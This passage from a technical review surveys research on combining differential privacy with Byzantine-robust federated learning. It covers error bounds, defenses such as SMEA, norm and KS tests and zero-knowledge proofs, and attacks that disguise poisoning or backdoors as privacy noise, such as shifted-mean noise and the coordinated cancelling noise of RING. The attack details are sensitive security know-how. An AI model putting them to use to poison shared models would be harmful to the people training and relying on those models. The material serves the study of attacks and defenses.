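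Zhang and Hu (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Variance Reduction and Differential Privacy*, tried to make federated training with privacy noise more robust without increasing the noise. Their privacy guarantee covers a client's whole dataset. Each client clips its weight change to a threshold C and adds noise, and the server averages the results under secure aggregation.

They first tested clipping and noise on their own. Under one strong attack on Fashion-MNIST, clipped averaging did better without noise when there were few attackers, but better with privacy noise when attackers made up between 10% and 25% of clients. Above 25%, both versions failed. Privacy noise can therefore weaken an attack on plain averaging, although Bulyan did much better than either version.

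Zhang and Hu then bounded the squared error of a single average, for clients that take one local step and all participate:

E‖A − g‖² ≤ 4V_in + 2B + ds²/n + 4G².

V_in is the sampling variance within honest clients, and B is the mean squared norm of the attackers' updates. The bound helps identify sources of error, but we cannot use it to show that training makes progress. If the server took no step, its squared error would be at most G², a quarter of the bound's last term.

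Their method, FedVRDP, reduces the first three terms. Clients use momentum during local training and reset it each round because a phone may not take part again for a long time. The server also selects the 30% of parameters with the largest values in the current model, and clients send noisy updates for only those. This cuts the noise term to 30% of its previous size. This selection reveals nothing new about clients' data because the server bases it on a model that already includes privacy noise. With fewer parameters to send, clients can also use a lower clipping threshold, which limits the attackers' updates.

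Zhang and Hu trained a network of 1.6 million parameters on Fashion-MNIST. Each of the 6,000 clients held 10 images, and 100 clients took part in each round. They used two attacks, Fang and AGR, both designed to push the model against the direction of honest updates. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Share of attackers | ε for the whole run | Fang attack | AGR attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
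| Bulyan | 20% | no privacy | 63.2 | 61.9 |
| FedVRDP | 20% | 1.01 | 74.6 | 77.3 |
| Private clipped averaging | 25% | 2.02 | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| FedVRDP | 25% | 1.01 | 65.3 | 75.0 |

Averaging reached 85.9% accuracy without noise or attackers. FedVRDP was less accurate than that but more accurate than Bulyan, which ran without privacy noise. On a second task, predicting text from Shakespeare, FedVRDP and Bulyan were about equal under AGR.

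These results assume an attacker who can tamper with local training but then clips and adds noise like everyone else. A separate verification method is supposed to enforce the clipping and noise. An attacker who skipped clipping, as in Kerkouche and colleagues' test, could still add a vector of any size to the sum.

The privacy guarantee also depends on secure aggregation. Zhang and Hu give the ratio of s to C as 1.4 in one place and 0.14 in another. The two values agree if the first describes the summed noise of 100 clients, since √100 × 0.14 = 1.4. On that reading, each client would have to add ten times as much noise for the same protection if the server inspected updates one by one, as Krum does.

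Even with the smaller amount, the average has a signal-to-noise ratio of at most about 0.01. Training can still succeed because privacy noise has mean zero and partly averages out over the 180 rounds.

### The combined cost of privacy and robustness

The 2021 results did not settle whether the conflict came from the problem itself or from the rules and proofs. To address this, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) studied the smallest error any algorithm can achieve in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. In their setting, clients do not trust the server with their data, so each adds its own noise. ε now covers everything a client sends over the whole run.

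With m records per client, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that the gap to the minimum loss must be at least of order

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · V_out.

The first term is the error from privacy alone. The last is the error from attackers alone, which depends on V_out, the variance between honest clients' true gradients. The middle term is the extra error from having both, and equals f/d times the first. For 6 attackers and 100,000 parameters, that is 0.006% of the privacy error, apart from constants.

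The proof of the middle term starts with one client whose private records are a mixture of +1 and −1. Another f clients hold only −1, and the rest hold only +1. The server does not know which clients are honest, so its estimate must be accurate for every group of n − f clients. An algorithm that was too accurate would reveal the first client's average more precisely than differential privacy allows.

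The complete lower bound applies only when ε is very small, below about 0.013 for 20 clients with 10,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues note that another proof technique would remove this restriction but give a somewhat weaker bound.

They also give an algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, whose error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor for smooth, strongly convex losses. Each client clips the gradient of every example, averages them, adds noise and sends a running average of its noisy gradients. For a long run with small batches, the noise needed is

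s = c · 2G√(T ln(1/δ)) / (mε)

for some constant c. The batch size has dropped out. A larger batch dilutes each record more, but it also makes each record more likely to take part, and the two effects cancel. The 2021 papers fixed the budget for each step, which made larger batches look like the main remedy. With a budget for the whole run, having more records per client matters most.

The noise variance grows in proportion to T, but momentum and decreasing step sizes reduce its effect in proportion to 1/T, so the error from noise settles at a level that depends on m. For non-convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the squared gradient norm. The privacy term in that bound falls as 1/(mε) instead of 1/(mε)².

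To match the lower bound, the server needs a new aggregation rule. Earlier guarantees compare a rule's error with the total variance of honest updates, which is ds² for privacy noise. Allouah and colleagues instead compare the error with the variance in the direction where honest updates differ most, the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. Their rule, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), computes this variance for every group of n − f updates and averages the group with the lowest value. If the server uses the coordinate-wise or geometric median, the upper bound's middle term is d times as large, which makes it six times the privacy term in the example.

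SMEA is too slow for large federations because it checks every group. Its error also matches the lower bound only up to constant factors. For 6 attackers among 20 clients, the constants in the convergence theorem make the bound on the noise variance about 750 times as large as it would be without attackers. The theorem shows that the combined error from privacy and robustness need not grow faster with model size than the error from privacy alone, but the combined error may still be large in a real federation.

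Allouah and colleagues reject the 2021 conclusion that combining privacy and robustness is impractical, because it rested on a restrictive definition of resilience. Guerraoui co-authored all three papers, and he and his colleagues have since added a note to the October 2021 follow-up that refers readers to the newer analysis.

### What privacy noise changes for an attacker

Privacy noise lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) even without an attack. Suppose 20 clients train a model with 100,000 parameters, clip gradients at norm 1 and use batches of 2,100. The true gradient has norm 0.5. Without privacy noise, an honest update lies at most about 0.02 from the true gradient, and the average of all 20 updates has an SNR of at least 14,000. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ per step, the privacy noise on each update has a norm of about 3.2, and the SNR of the average falls to 0.5.

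The noise also widens the range of updates that a filter must accept. A distance-based rule that rejected every vector more than 1 from the true gradient would reject all the honest clients. Attackers can send vectors 3.2 from the true gradient without standing out, compared with about 0.02 without the noise.

Attackers who send independent noise gain little from this extra room. If six of the 20 clients send pure noise as large as the privacy noise, the SNR of a plain average falls from 0.5 to 0.24. Most of the damage comes from the honest clients' own noise.

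Attackers gain much more by coordinating a shift. Suppose all six send the true gradient plus a vector of norm 3.2 that points in the opposite direction. In a plain average, this moves the server's step by 0.96, which exceeds the signal of 0.5, so the step increases the loss. Without privacy noise, a shift that stayed within the spread of honest updates would move the average by only 0.006.

Krum does even worse than averaging here. As it does under the attack in *A Little Is Enough*, it selects one of the identical vectors, so the server steps uphill, and the step is more than five times as long as the true gradient. SMEA resists this attack because the honest noise is spread across many directions, while the attackers all shift their updates in the same one. The largest variance in any direction is about 0.7 for a group of 14 honest updates, but at least 2.5 for a group that includes all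 six attackers. A single attacker's update looks like an honest one, so SMEA may include it, but the server's step still goes downhill on average.

If a trusted server adds the noise after aggregation, as in Xiang and colleagues' design, honest updates reach the robust rule without noise, so their spread does not widen.

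## Attack noise that resembles privacy noise, 2020 to 2026

Attack noise and privacy noise often follow the same normal distribution, but they differ in how the client chooses the noise and what else it puts in the message.

| | Privacy noise | Attack noise |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | to keep the update from revealing a record | to slow or spoil training, or to hide another change to the update |
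| Scale | follows from the clipping threshold, the batch size and ε, which the protocol or the client sets | whatever the attacker chooses |
| Clipping beforehand | always, because the guarantee depends on it | optional |
| Mean | zero | zero in the simplest attacks, but the attacker can add a shift |
| Independence | a fresh draw for every client and round | attackers can share, coordinate or repeat their noise |
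| True update inside | yes | yes for additive noise, no for replacement noise |
| Privacy budget | every message uses up part of it | none |

### Why the noise does not reveal intent

Under the Gaussian mechanism, the standard deviation of the noise an honest client needs is proportional to 1/ε. In the previous section's federation of 20 clients and 100,000 parameters, ε = 0.5 per step requires a standard deviation of about 0.01. An attacker could clip its gradients as the protocol requires and then add zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is what an honest client would do if it wanted ε = 0.05. If both hold the same data, their messages have the same probability distribution, so no test can tell them apart, however many rounds it covers.

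An attacker and a client that adds noise for privacy also do the same damage. Either one, among 19 ordinary clients, raises the variance of the average about sixfold and lowers its signal-to-noise ratio from 0.5 to 0.08. A server that only needs training to converge can therefore limit a noisy update, or give it less weight, without knowing why it is noisy. Intent matters more if the server expels clients, because it might expel those with the most sensitive data.

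The ambiguity disappears if the protocol fixes one ε for everyone. Noise ten times the agreed scale then violates the protocol, whether malice or faulty software caused it. An attacker that clips its gradient and adds independent noise at the agreed scale follows the protocol and does no more harm than an honest client.

### What the server can still observe

With 100,000 parameters, the server can estimate the standard deviation of a client's noise to within about 1%. It can also check whether the client's message contains a gradient by taking the inner product of that message with the average of the other 19 clients' messages. If those clients are honest and all data come from the same distribution, the result is about 0.25 for a message that contains the gradient and about zero for pure noise. At the usual noise scale, the result typically varies by 0.009, so one round is enough. At ten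 times that scale, it varies by 0.09, and the server needs several rounds to be sure.

Averaging one client's messages over many rounds, as momentum does, also exposes a constant shift. Comparing different clients' messages can reveal shared noise, because independent noise vectors would be almost perpendicular.

Differences in client data make some of these signs unreliable. A hospital with unusual patients may send a gradient that is nearly perpendicular to the others, or one that differs from the average in the same way every round. The server also cannot see whether a client tracks a privacy budget or why it chose its noise scale. With secure aggregation, the server cannot perform any of these checks.

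Additive, independent, zero-mean noise is suspicious only in its scale, but it is a weak attack, so researchers have concentrated on attackers who use privacy noise to hide more harmful attacks.

### Hiding a bias in privacy noise

This idea came from work on sensors and databases. In 2020 Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy*, asked how far an attacker can bias a privacy-protected measurement without standing out. An honest measurement follows a known density f₀. The attacker chooses another density fₐ with the highest possible mean, while keeping the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two at or below a limit γ. This divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio, a measure of how quickly false measurements give themselves away. The best attack is

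fₐ(y) ∝ f₀(y) · e^(y/κ),

with κ chosen so that the divergence equals γ. For normal noise of standard deviation s, this leaves the variance unchanged and moves the mean by s√(2γ). At γ = 0.1 the shift is 0.45s. For a given γ, halving ε doubles the noise and so doubles the bias an attacker can hide.

Giraldo and colleagues studied how privacy noise can hide attacks on traffic sensors in California. The usual detector predicts the traffic on each stretch of road from the flows in and out, then compares the prediction with the reading. Adding privacy noise to the readings let an attacker falsify them by a larger amount without being detected. The researchers designed a detector with a worst-case guarantee by assuming that the attacker knows the detector and responds in the most damaging way.

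They also describe a sequential test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios over many messages until there is enough evidence for a decision. Against the attack above, the sum grows by γ per message on average, so at γ = 0.1 it takes about 70 messages to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. This calculation assumes that the defender knows fₐ, but Giraldo and colleagues note that in practice the defender does not.

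Other work describes the same trade-off. *Security Versus Privacy* proves that, when an attacker adds a false bias to noisy answers, privacy multiplied by security is constant, where security is measured by how sharply the divergence rises with the bias. For normal noise, privacy is proportional to the variance s² and security to 1/s². Unsal and Önen (2022), in *Calibrating the attack to sensitivity in differentially private mechanisms*, derive thresholds for detecting an attacker who inserts extra data. For energy systems, Hossain, Badsha and Shen (2021), in *Privacy, Security, and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private CPES Data*, argue that existing anomaly detectors do not keep the impact of such attacks low while preserving privacy and usefulness.

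If γ = 0.1 applies to a whole model update, the shift vector can have a length of at most 0.45s. In the example with 100,000 parameters, that is 0.0045, compared with a true gradient of norm 0.5. This limit assumes an ideal detector that has the exact honest gradient. A distance-based rule lacks that information and, as the previous section showed, can accept a shift of length 3.2 in the same federation. Much of the shift an attacker can make therefore depends on information the detector lacks or properties it doesn't check.

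### A shift that adjusts during training

*Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (Hossain, Badsha and colleagues, 2025) adapted the attack to federated training. Compromised clients add Gaussian noise with the same variance as honest privacy noise, but with its mean shifted by s√(2γ). The paper assumes that operators publish ε and the type of noise, as Apple and Google have done, so the attackers know the noise scale. The attackers also measure the shared model's loss on their own data each round and strengthen, weaken or suspend the shift accordingly.

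Suppose 3 of 30 clients attack with γ = 0.7. They move the average of each parameter by 0.12s per round, while the honest privacy noise left in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.18s. The noise partly cancels from round to round but the shift does not, so after three rounds the accumulated shift is larger than the accumulated noise.

Hossain and colleagues trained a model with ε = 0.7 to predict household electricity use from about two million measurements. They compared their attack with "random malicious devices," which send random parameters no larger than the clipping threshold. The Norm detector measures each update's distance from the average of the other updates. The Accuracy detector compares the update with that average on validation data, and the Mix detector rejects an update if either of the other two detectors does.

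| Detector | Share of attackers | Detector accuracy, random devices | Detector accuracy, shifted noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 30% | 92.2% | 85.4% | 6.8 points |
| Accuracy | 10% | 86.8% | 74.2% | 12.6 points |
| Mix | 10% | 94.6% | 80.8% | 13.8 points |

The improvements of 6.8%, 12.6% and 13.8% in the abstract are differences in detector accuracy, measured in percentage points. Each comes from a single combination of attacker share and detector threshold. However, with 30% attackers and a looser threshold, the Norm detector at first caught the attack easily. The model's loss was still higher than under random devices in every case the paper reports.

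These figures are weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect. If detector accuracy means the share of updates classified correctly, a detector that accepted everything would score 90% with 10% attackers. The Accuracy detector scored lower under both attacks. Random parameters are also an easy baseline to beat.

The shifted mean also leaves a trace that these detectors do not test for. At γ = 0.7, each parameter's noise has a mean of 1.18s. If the shift has the same sign in every parameter, the noise averaged over the whole message is also about 1.18s. In a model with only 1,000 parameters, honest noise typically averages within 0.03s of zero. Mixed signs would hide the shift in this average, but the shift would still recur from round to round.

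When 2 of 30 clients were malicious, Krum narrowed the gap in loss between training with and without the attack. It also raised the loss in both cases, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to Krum rejecting useful but noisy updates.

### Letting a learned policy choose ε

Hossain and colleagues' own defense, rDP, reduces the attacker's cover by choosing a suitable ε before training begins. A larger ε leaves less room for a hidden shift but weakens privacy. The defense uses Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step the program raises ε, lowers it or leaves it alone, and its reward is

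ψ₁ · (highest attack loss / attack loss) + ψ₂ · (highest normal loss / normal loss) + ψ₃/ε.

The two losses are the shared model's losses with and without an attack, which the designer measures beforehand at each ε. The designer also sets the weights ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃.

In the experiments, the accumulated reward leveled off after about 100 learning episodes, and the program's estimates of future reward after about 60,000. Without Krum, the program found two good values of ε, about 0.98 for stronger privacy and about 1.31 for the lowest loss.

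This is evidence that the program learned to maximize its reward, but not that it made training secure. The losses at each ε are already known, so the designer could calculate the rewards and pick the best ε without any learning. The result also depends on the chosen weights and on losses measured under one attack, and a different attack could change the best ε.

Raising ε from 0.7 to 1.31 reduces both the noise and the attacker's shift at a given γ by 46%. The remaining shift still points the same way every round. Hossain and colleagues report no detector accuracy at the chosen levels, so it is unclear whether attackers would be easier to catch. They also suggest comparing the observed loss with the expected loss during training, but say a normal loss could mean either that there is no attack or that it is too weak to matter. rDP is therefore best seen as a way to choose a privacy setting,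 and a server could combine it with a robust rule.

### Poisoning under local differential privacy

In local differential privacy, each client randomizes its own report. Some protocols then enlarge the reported values so that the randomness averages out, which also enlarges the influence of a dishonest client. Cheu, Smith and Ullman studied the manipulation of locally private protocols more generally. LDP-FL, one of three protocols tested by Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, is a simple example. For a parameter between c − r and c + r, a client sends one of two values:

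c + rk or c − rk, where k = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected value equal to the true parameter. An attacker can instead send c + rk every time. The server cannot reject a value just because it equals c + rk, since honest clients send it too.

Stronger privacy makes k larger, from 2.8 at ε = 0.75 to 20 at ε = 0.1. If 10% of clients always send the upper value, they push the average up by 0.28r at ε = 0.75 and by 2r at ε = 0.1, which can take it outside the range of any honest parameter.

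In the other two protocols, LDPSGD and PrivateFL, clients clip each example's gradient and add Gaussian noise. PrivateFL also gives each client an input layer that the client does not share. Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers with 20 clients and compared random messages with attacks that train the model to increase its loss. In some versions of these attacks, the attackers skip the noise that honest clients add. In the stronger attacks, they also scale up their update so that it outweighs the honest ones in the average.

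The table gives the error rate in percent when 2 of the 20 clients attack and the server uses plain averaging. Random messages are Gaussian noise in LDPSGD and random choices between the two allowed values in LDP-FL. In the last two columns, attackers apply the protocol's noise.

| Protocol | Data | No attack | Random messages | Reversed training | Reversed training, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
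| LDPSGD | MNIST | 5.2 | 30.9 | 84.7 | 88.7 |
| LDPSGD | Fashion-MNIST | 22.4 | 40.0 | 55.9 | 90.0 |
| LDPSGD | CIFAR-10, large network | 36.8 | 54.0 | 60.6 | 90.0 |
| LDP-FL | MNIST | 11.3 | 56.3 | 64.1 | 89.1 |
| LDP-FL | Fashion-MNIST | 18.9 | 55.3 | 48.3 | 89.0 |
| LDP-FL | CIFAR-10, large network | 21.7 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 86.0 |

With ten classes, guessing gives an error of 90%. Random messages did considerable damage, but reversed training did more in all but one row, and the scaled version brought every model's error close to 90%.

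Robust rules held up much better against the same attacks. The next table shows error rates on Fashion-MNIST with 3 attackers among 20 clients and no scaling.

| Protocol | Rule | No attack | Attackers add privacy noise | Attackers skip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD | Multi-Krum | 22.4 | 30.6 | 22.5 |
| LDPSGD | Trimmed mean | 22.2 | 32.1 | 30.8 |
| PrivateFL | Multi-Krum | 22.2 | 23.4 | 22.3 |
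| PrivateFL | Trimmed mean | 22.3 | 30.4 | 55.5 |
| LDP-FL | Multi-Krum | 18.7 | 19.0 | 18.6 |

Multi-Krum lost noticeable accuracy in only one case, when attackers in LDPSGD added the same noise as honest clients. Attackers who skipped the noise had almost no effect on Multi-Krum's accuracy, which suggests that privacy noise helped hide the attack. The trimmed mean was less reliable, and under PrivateFL it did much worse when attackers skipped the noise.

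Wang and colleagues then assumed that attackers can read every honest update and keep their own within the range that the server's rule accepts. In LDPSGD and PrivateFL, 15% of clients attacking this way raised the error under Multi-Krum above 60%, and 20% raised it to nearly 80%. LDP-FL with Multi-Krum withstood more attackers on the two simpler datasets, where serious damage required 20% to 25% of clients. On CIFAR-10, its limit was 5% for a small network and 10% for a large one. Multi-Krum also weakened when clients held different data, and two attackers could then stop LDPSGD and PrivateFL from converging.

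Most of these tests used little privacy noise. In LDPSGD and PrivateFL, ε for the whole run was 13 on the simpler datasets and 85 on CIFAR-10. Even an ε of 13 allows an output to be about 440,000 times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbor. When Wang and colleagues lowered the total ε to 0.75, controlling 5% to 10% of clients was enough for a highly effective attack, even against robust aggregation rules. Some of the error in that test may come from the stronger privacy noise, which makes training harder even without an attack.

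In LDP-FL, training was stable at ε = 0.674 and failed at 0.673. Wang and colleagues call this a critical threshold. But k differs by only slightly more than 0.1% between these two values of ε, so the failure may reflect an unstable training setup more than a general limit on privacy.

### Noise that cancels between attackers

Attackers can also use noise purely as a disguise. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack called RING. The malicious clients coordinate their noise so that each message looks about as noisy as an honest one, but the noise adds up to zero across the group, leaving the backdoor at full strength in the server's average.

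In the main tests, six of the 30 clients in each round were malicious. On average across four datasets and six defenses, the backdoor worked on 90.3% of the inputs meant to trigger it, compared with 57.5% when attackers added ordinary privacy noise and 51.9% when they added none.

Some defenses worked when the attack noise was poorly disguised as privacy noise. With only two attackers, whose noise vectors are exact opposites, the MESAS defense cut the backdoor's success rate on handwritten digits to 4%, but the model's accuracy was only 53%, compared with 90% without a defense. With six attackers and weaker privacy noise (ε = 10), the Krum, Flame and FreqFed defenses kept the success rate on the same data between 11% and 14%, with accuracy of at least 90%.

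Countermeasures aimed at RING itself also reduced the model's accuracy. Adding noise at the server after aggregation lowered the backdoor's success from 99.9% to 42.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 11.2%. Discarding updates at random reduced accuracy more than it reduced the backdoor's success.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that noise that looks normal in each message can still look abnormal when several messages are compared. If six attackers form one group, the noise of any two has a correlation of −0.2. In a model with 100,000 parameters, independent noise vectors typically have correlations within about 0.003 of zero. A server that can read individual updates might therefore detect the group by looking for negative correlations, if noise makes up most of each message.

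## Checking a client's noise by statistical test or proof, 2021 to 2026

A server has to compare several messages to notice noise that cancels between attackers. If the protocol fixes how much noise every client must add, the server can also check each message on its own, because it knows the statistics an honest message should have. If secure aggregation hides the messages, clients can attach cryptographic proofs instead. If clients transmit by radio at the same moment, the server receives only the sum of their signals, and the main protection left is the limit on each transmitter's power.

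### Testing the length and distribution of the noise

Suppose every honest client adds normal noise with the same standard deviation s to each coordinate of its gradient, and the noise is so large that the gradient hardly affects the length of the message. If the message has d coordinates, its squared norm has mean ds² and standard deviation s²√(2d). For 100,000 coordinates, the standard deviation of the squared norm is only 0.45% of its mean.

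Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning*, turned this into a norm test. (A different group proposed the 2026 design in which a trusted server adds the noise.) The server accepts a message only if its squared norm lies within three standard deviations of ds², a band of ±1.3% for 100,000 parameters. An honest message passes about 99.7% of the time.

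The test is sensitive to excess noise. If the variance of a client's noise is 2% too high, the noise's squared norm is on average 4.5 standard deviations too high, and the server rejects about 93% of the client's messages. An attacker that sends pure noise must therefore match the scale of an honest client's noise almost exactly.

A message can have the right length and still look nothing like normal noise, for example if a few coordinates are huge and the rest are zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of coordinates with a normal distribution. For every value x, the server computes the fraction of the message's coordinates that lie below x and the fraction expected from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two. Xiang and colleagues reject a message if honest noise would produce so large a gap less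 than 5% of the time, so they also reject about one honest message in 20. With 100,000 coordinates, the cutoff is a gap of about 0.0043.

The KS test easily detects a shift that has the same sign in every coordinate. A shift of about 0.011s per coordinate reaches the test's limit. The shifted-noise attack by Hossain and colleagues, at γ = 0.7, moves each coordinate by 1.18s, about 110 times as much.

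### Why the tests limit variance but not bias

A shift is harder to detect if its sign varies between coordinates. Adding a fixed vector v to a client's noise raises the expected squared norm by ‖v‖². For 100,000 parameters and noise with standard deviation s in each coordinate, a vector of norm 21s raises the squared norm by just one of its own standard deviations, and about 98% of such messages pass the norm test. At a norm of 37s, half still pass. A shift of that size with mixed signs, spread evenly, changes each coordinate by only 0.12s, and the gap in the KS test stays below half the test's limit.

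A shift of 21s is very large along its own direction, where honest noise has a standard deviation of only s. The norm test misses it because the test adds up all 100,000 directions, and the random variation in the total hides a shift of this size in one of them.

An honest gradient is also a fixed vector inside the noise, so the norm test responds to it in the same way as to an attacker's shift. In the federation from earlier sections, with batches of 2,100 and s of about 0.01, the true gradient has norm 0.5, or about 50s. It would raise the squared norm by 5.5 standard deviations, so the server would reject nearly every honest message. For the test to work, honest gradients must be much shorter relative to the noise. But a test that accepts a gradient of a given length also accepts a reversed gradient of that length.

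### A protocol that adds a check on direction

Xiang and colleagues designed the clients' side of the protocol around these tests. Clients use batches of 8 or 16 examples so that privacy noise dominates each message, whereas the 2021 papers recommended large batches. Clients also scale each example's gradient to norm 1, instead of only shrinking the long ones, and use momentum.

The tests are the first stage of the server's aggregation rule. If a message fails, the server replaces it with zeros. On its own, this stage can let a large bias through. In the experiments on the MNIST digits with ε = 2 for the whole run, s was about 0.05 and the model had 21,802 parameters. At these values, a shift of 25s, or about 1.2, has an even chance of passing the norm test, while the gradient in an honest message has a norm of at most 1. An attacker could therefore send a full-length reversed gradient.

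Xiang and colleagues describe a stronger attack on the first stage by attackers who can read the honest messages. Each attacker adds up the honest messages, reverses the sum, divides it by the square root of the number of honest clients, and sends the result. The division brings the noise back to the scale of an honest message's noise, so the attackers' messages pass as often as honest ones. With 20 honest clients, five attackers are enough to reverse the average. But the attackers all send the same vector, so a server that compared messages would notice.

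The second stage checks direction. The server holds two labeled examples per class, or 20 for MNIST, and computes a gradient from them. In each round it does the following:

1. It takes the inner product of every client's message with its own gradient, which gives each client a score.
2. It averages the top γn scores, where γ is the share of clients it believes to be honest, and sets every score below that average to zero.
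3. It adds the scores to each client's running total from earlier rounds.
4. It sums the messages of the γn clients with the highest totals, all with equal weight, and divides by n.

The inner product works better than distances between messages because it measures noise in only one direction, where the standard deviation is s instead of s√d. The running totals help when even that noise hides the gradient in a single round.

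Xiang and colleagues compared their method's accuracy with figures from *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* and from a 2022 method by Heng Zhu and Qing Ling, in which clients send only signs.

| Data and attack | Method | Attackers | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, *A Little Is Enough* | 2021 paper | 40% | 3.46 | 61% |
| | Xiang and colleagues | 60% | 2 | 79% |
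| Fashion-MNIST, *Fall of Empires* | 2021 paper | 40% | 3.46 | 75% |
| | Xiang and colleagues | 60% | 2 | 80% |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | Zhu and Ling | 10% | 0.40 | 43% |
| | Xiang and colleagues | 60% | 0.125 | 86% |

The protocol also withstood attackers who flipped training labels and made up 90% of the clients. Accuracy stayed close to that of private training without attackers when ε was 0.5 or more, but fell noticeably on some datasets at 0.25 and 0.125. Attackers who behaved honestly for up to 80% of the run before turning malicious did little additional damage.

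These results depend on favorable conditions. The server has labeled data, which neither of the other two methods gives it. The largest model had only 33,736 parameters. Xiang and colleagues also kept the number of honest clients fixed at 10 or 20 and added attackers, so the 90% test on MNIST had 20 honest clients and 180 attackers. In a federation of 20 clients with 90% attackers, only two would be honest, and the privacy noise in their average would be about three times as large.

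The server also needs a reasonable estimate of γ. In one test with ε = 0.125 on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, half the clients were honest. When the server assumed that 80% were honest, accuracy under label flipping fell from 64% to 54%. Under Gaussian noise it stayed at 64%, which fits the theory that accepting some zero-mean noise does less harm than accepting updates with a consistent bias.

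Xiang and colleagues also claim to prove that the model ends up close to the optimum with any number of attackers. Their proof limits the length of the accepted messages but doesn't use their direction, so it would apply even if every accepted message pointed toward higher loss. The error seems to be in a lemma that holds for only one step size, because the proof also applies it to smaller ones. The experiments are better evidence for the protocol than the theorem is.

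### When clients choose their own privacy levels

Both statistical tests rely on a single value of s for all clients. A client that wants half the agreed ε must double its noise. This quadruples the noise's squared norm, so the server always rejects it.

If the server widened the band to accept any noise scale from s to 10s, a client whose noise has scale s could hide a shift of about 3,100s instead of 37s.

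Alternatively, each client could announce its noise scale, and the server could test the client's message against that scale. The test stays precise, but it confirms only that the noise matches the announcement. A client that announces ten times the usual scale can add 100 times the usual noise variance and hide a shift ten times as long. The server still has to decide how much weight to give such a client.

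### Proving the norm of a hidden update

With secure aggregation, the server cannot run either test because it never sees individual messages. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and does not stop a client from submitting a malformed update. Kerkouche and colleagues' attackers exploited this by multiplying their encrypted signs by 5,000.

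A zero-knowledge proof can close part of this gap by letting a prover convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *VFEFL* (2025) gives the standard requirements: an honest prover can convince the verifier, a dishonest one almost never can, and the verifier learns nothing about the data except that the statement is true.

*RoFL* (2021) uses these proofs to limit the size of updates. Each client sends a cryptographic commitment to every parameter of its update. A commitment hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves that the committed values are within a bound, either on each parameter (the L∞ norm) or on the length of the whole vector (the L2 norm). The server verifies the proofs, combines the commitments into a commitment to the sum, and recovers the sum by solving a small discrete-logarithm problem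 for each parameter.

The proofs make messages much larger. For a model with 262,000 parameters, each client sends 75 MB with an L2 proof and 51 MB with an L∞ proof, 72 and 48 times the size of the update alone. At the same rate per parameter, an update for ResNet-50 with an L2 proof would be about 7 GB per client in every round.

*RoFL* assumes that an attack can succeed only if at least 0.5% of the parameters exceed the bound, and it allows a 10⁻⁸ probability of missing such an attack. Under that assumption, checking about 3,700 randomly chosen parameters would be enough, but this check could miss an update with a few enormous values.

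Later systems differ mainly in how many messages clients exchange with the server and in what happens when someone cheats. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with several others, including EIFFeL and two versions of ACORN. In the table, C is the number of clients that help with decryption.

| System | Data each client sends grows as | Message rounds per aggregation | Finishes if clients cheat |
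|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | dn² | 4 | yes |
| RoFL | d + log n | 6 | no |
| ACORN-detect | d + log n | 7 | no |
| ACORN-robust | d + log² n | 6 + log n | yes |
| Armadillo | d + C | 3 | yes |

The last column matters because if a system aborts when it detects cheating, a single client can stop training by submitting one invalid proof every round, without adding any noise. EIFFeL avoids this and can enforce any check, not only a norm bound, but doubling the number of clients quadruples each client's work. ACORN-robust requires modest work per client but needs 9 to 13 message rounds for 1,000 clients, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each round.

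Armadillo reduces this to three by aggregating in two layers. Clients encrypt their updates, and the server adds the encrypted messages to get an encryption of the sum, which it can decrypt with the sum of the clients' keys. A second, much smaller aggregation supplies the sum of the keys, with help from the C selected clients. Each client proves that it carried out its steps correctly and that its update respects the norm bound. Ma and colleagues report up to 8.9 times the speed of ACORN-robust for computing a sum, with about 1.6 times the computation per client when the norm proofs are included. Their parameters assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out. The server must also follow the protocol.

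The guarantee is that malicious clients can affect the result only by submitting a false update within the allowed range. This is roughly the protection given by norm clipping on a server that can see every update. Privacy noise weakens this protection because the bound must allow for honest clients' noise. Secure aggregation lets each of 20 clients add 1/√20 as much noise as it would need alone. Even so, with the settings of the earlier federation but 10 million parameters, each client's noise has a norm of about 7. If the bound is 7.2, six attackers can push the average uphill by about 2.2, while 14 honest clients with gradients of norm 0.5 push it downhill by 0.35.

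Two other systems check hidden updates in different ways. *PRECAD* (2021) splits each update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. The servers can jointly check that the client has clipped its update without either learning what it contains, but they can reconstruct the update if they pool their shares. *ByzSFL* (2025) adds a check on direction. It builds on FLTrust, which weights each update by its similarity to a gradient the server computes from its own data, but has each client calculate its own weight and prove that the calculation is correct. Pure noise gets a weight near zero because it is almost perpendicular to the server's gradient.

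### Proving that noise is genuine

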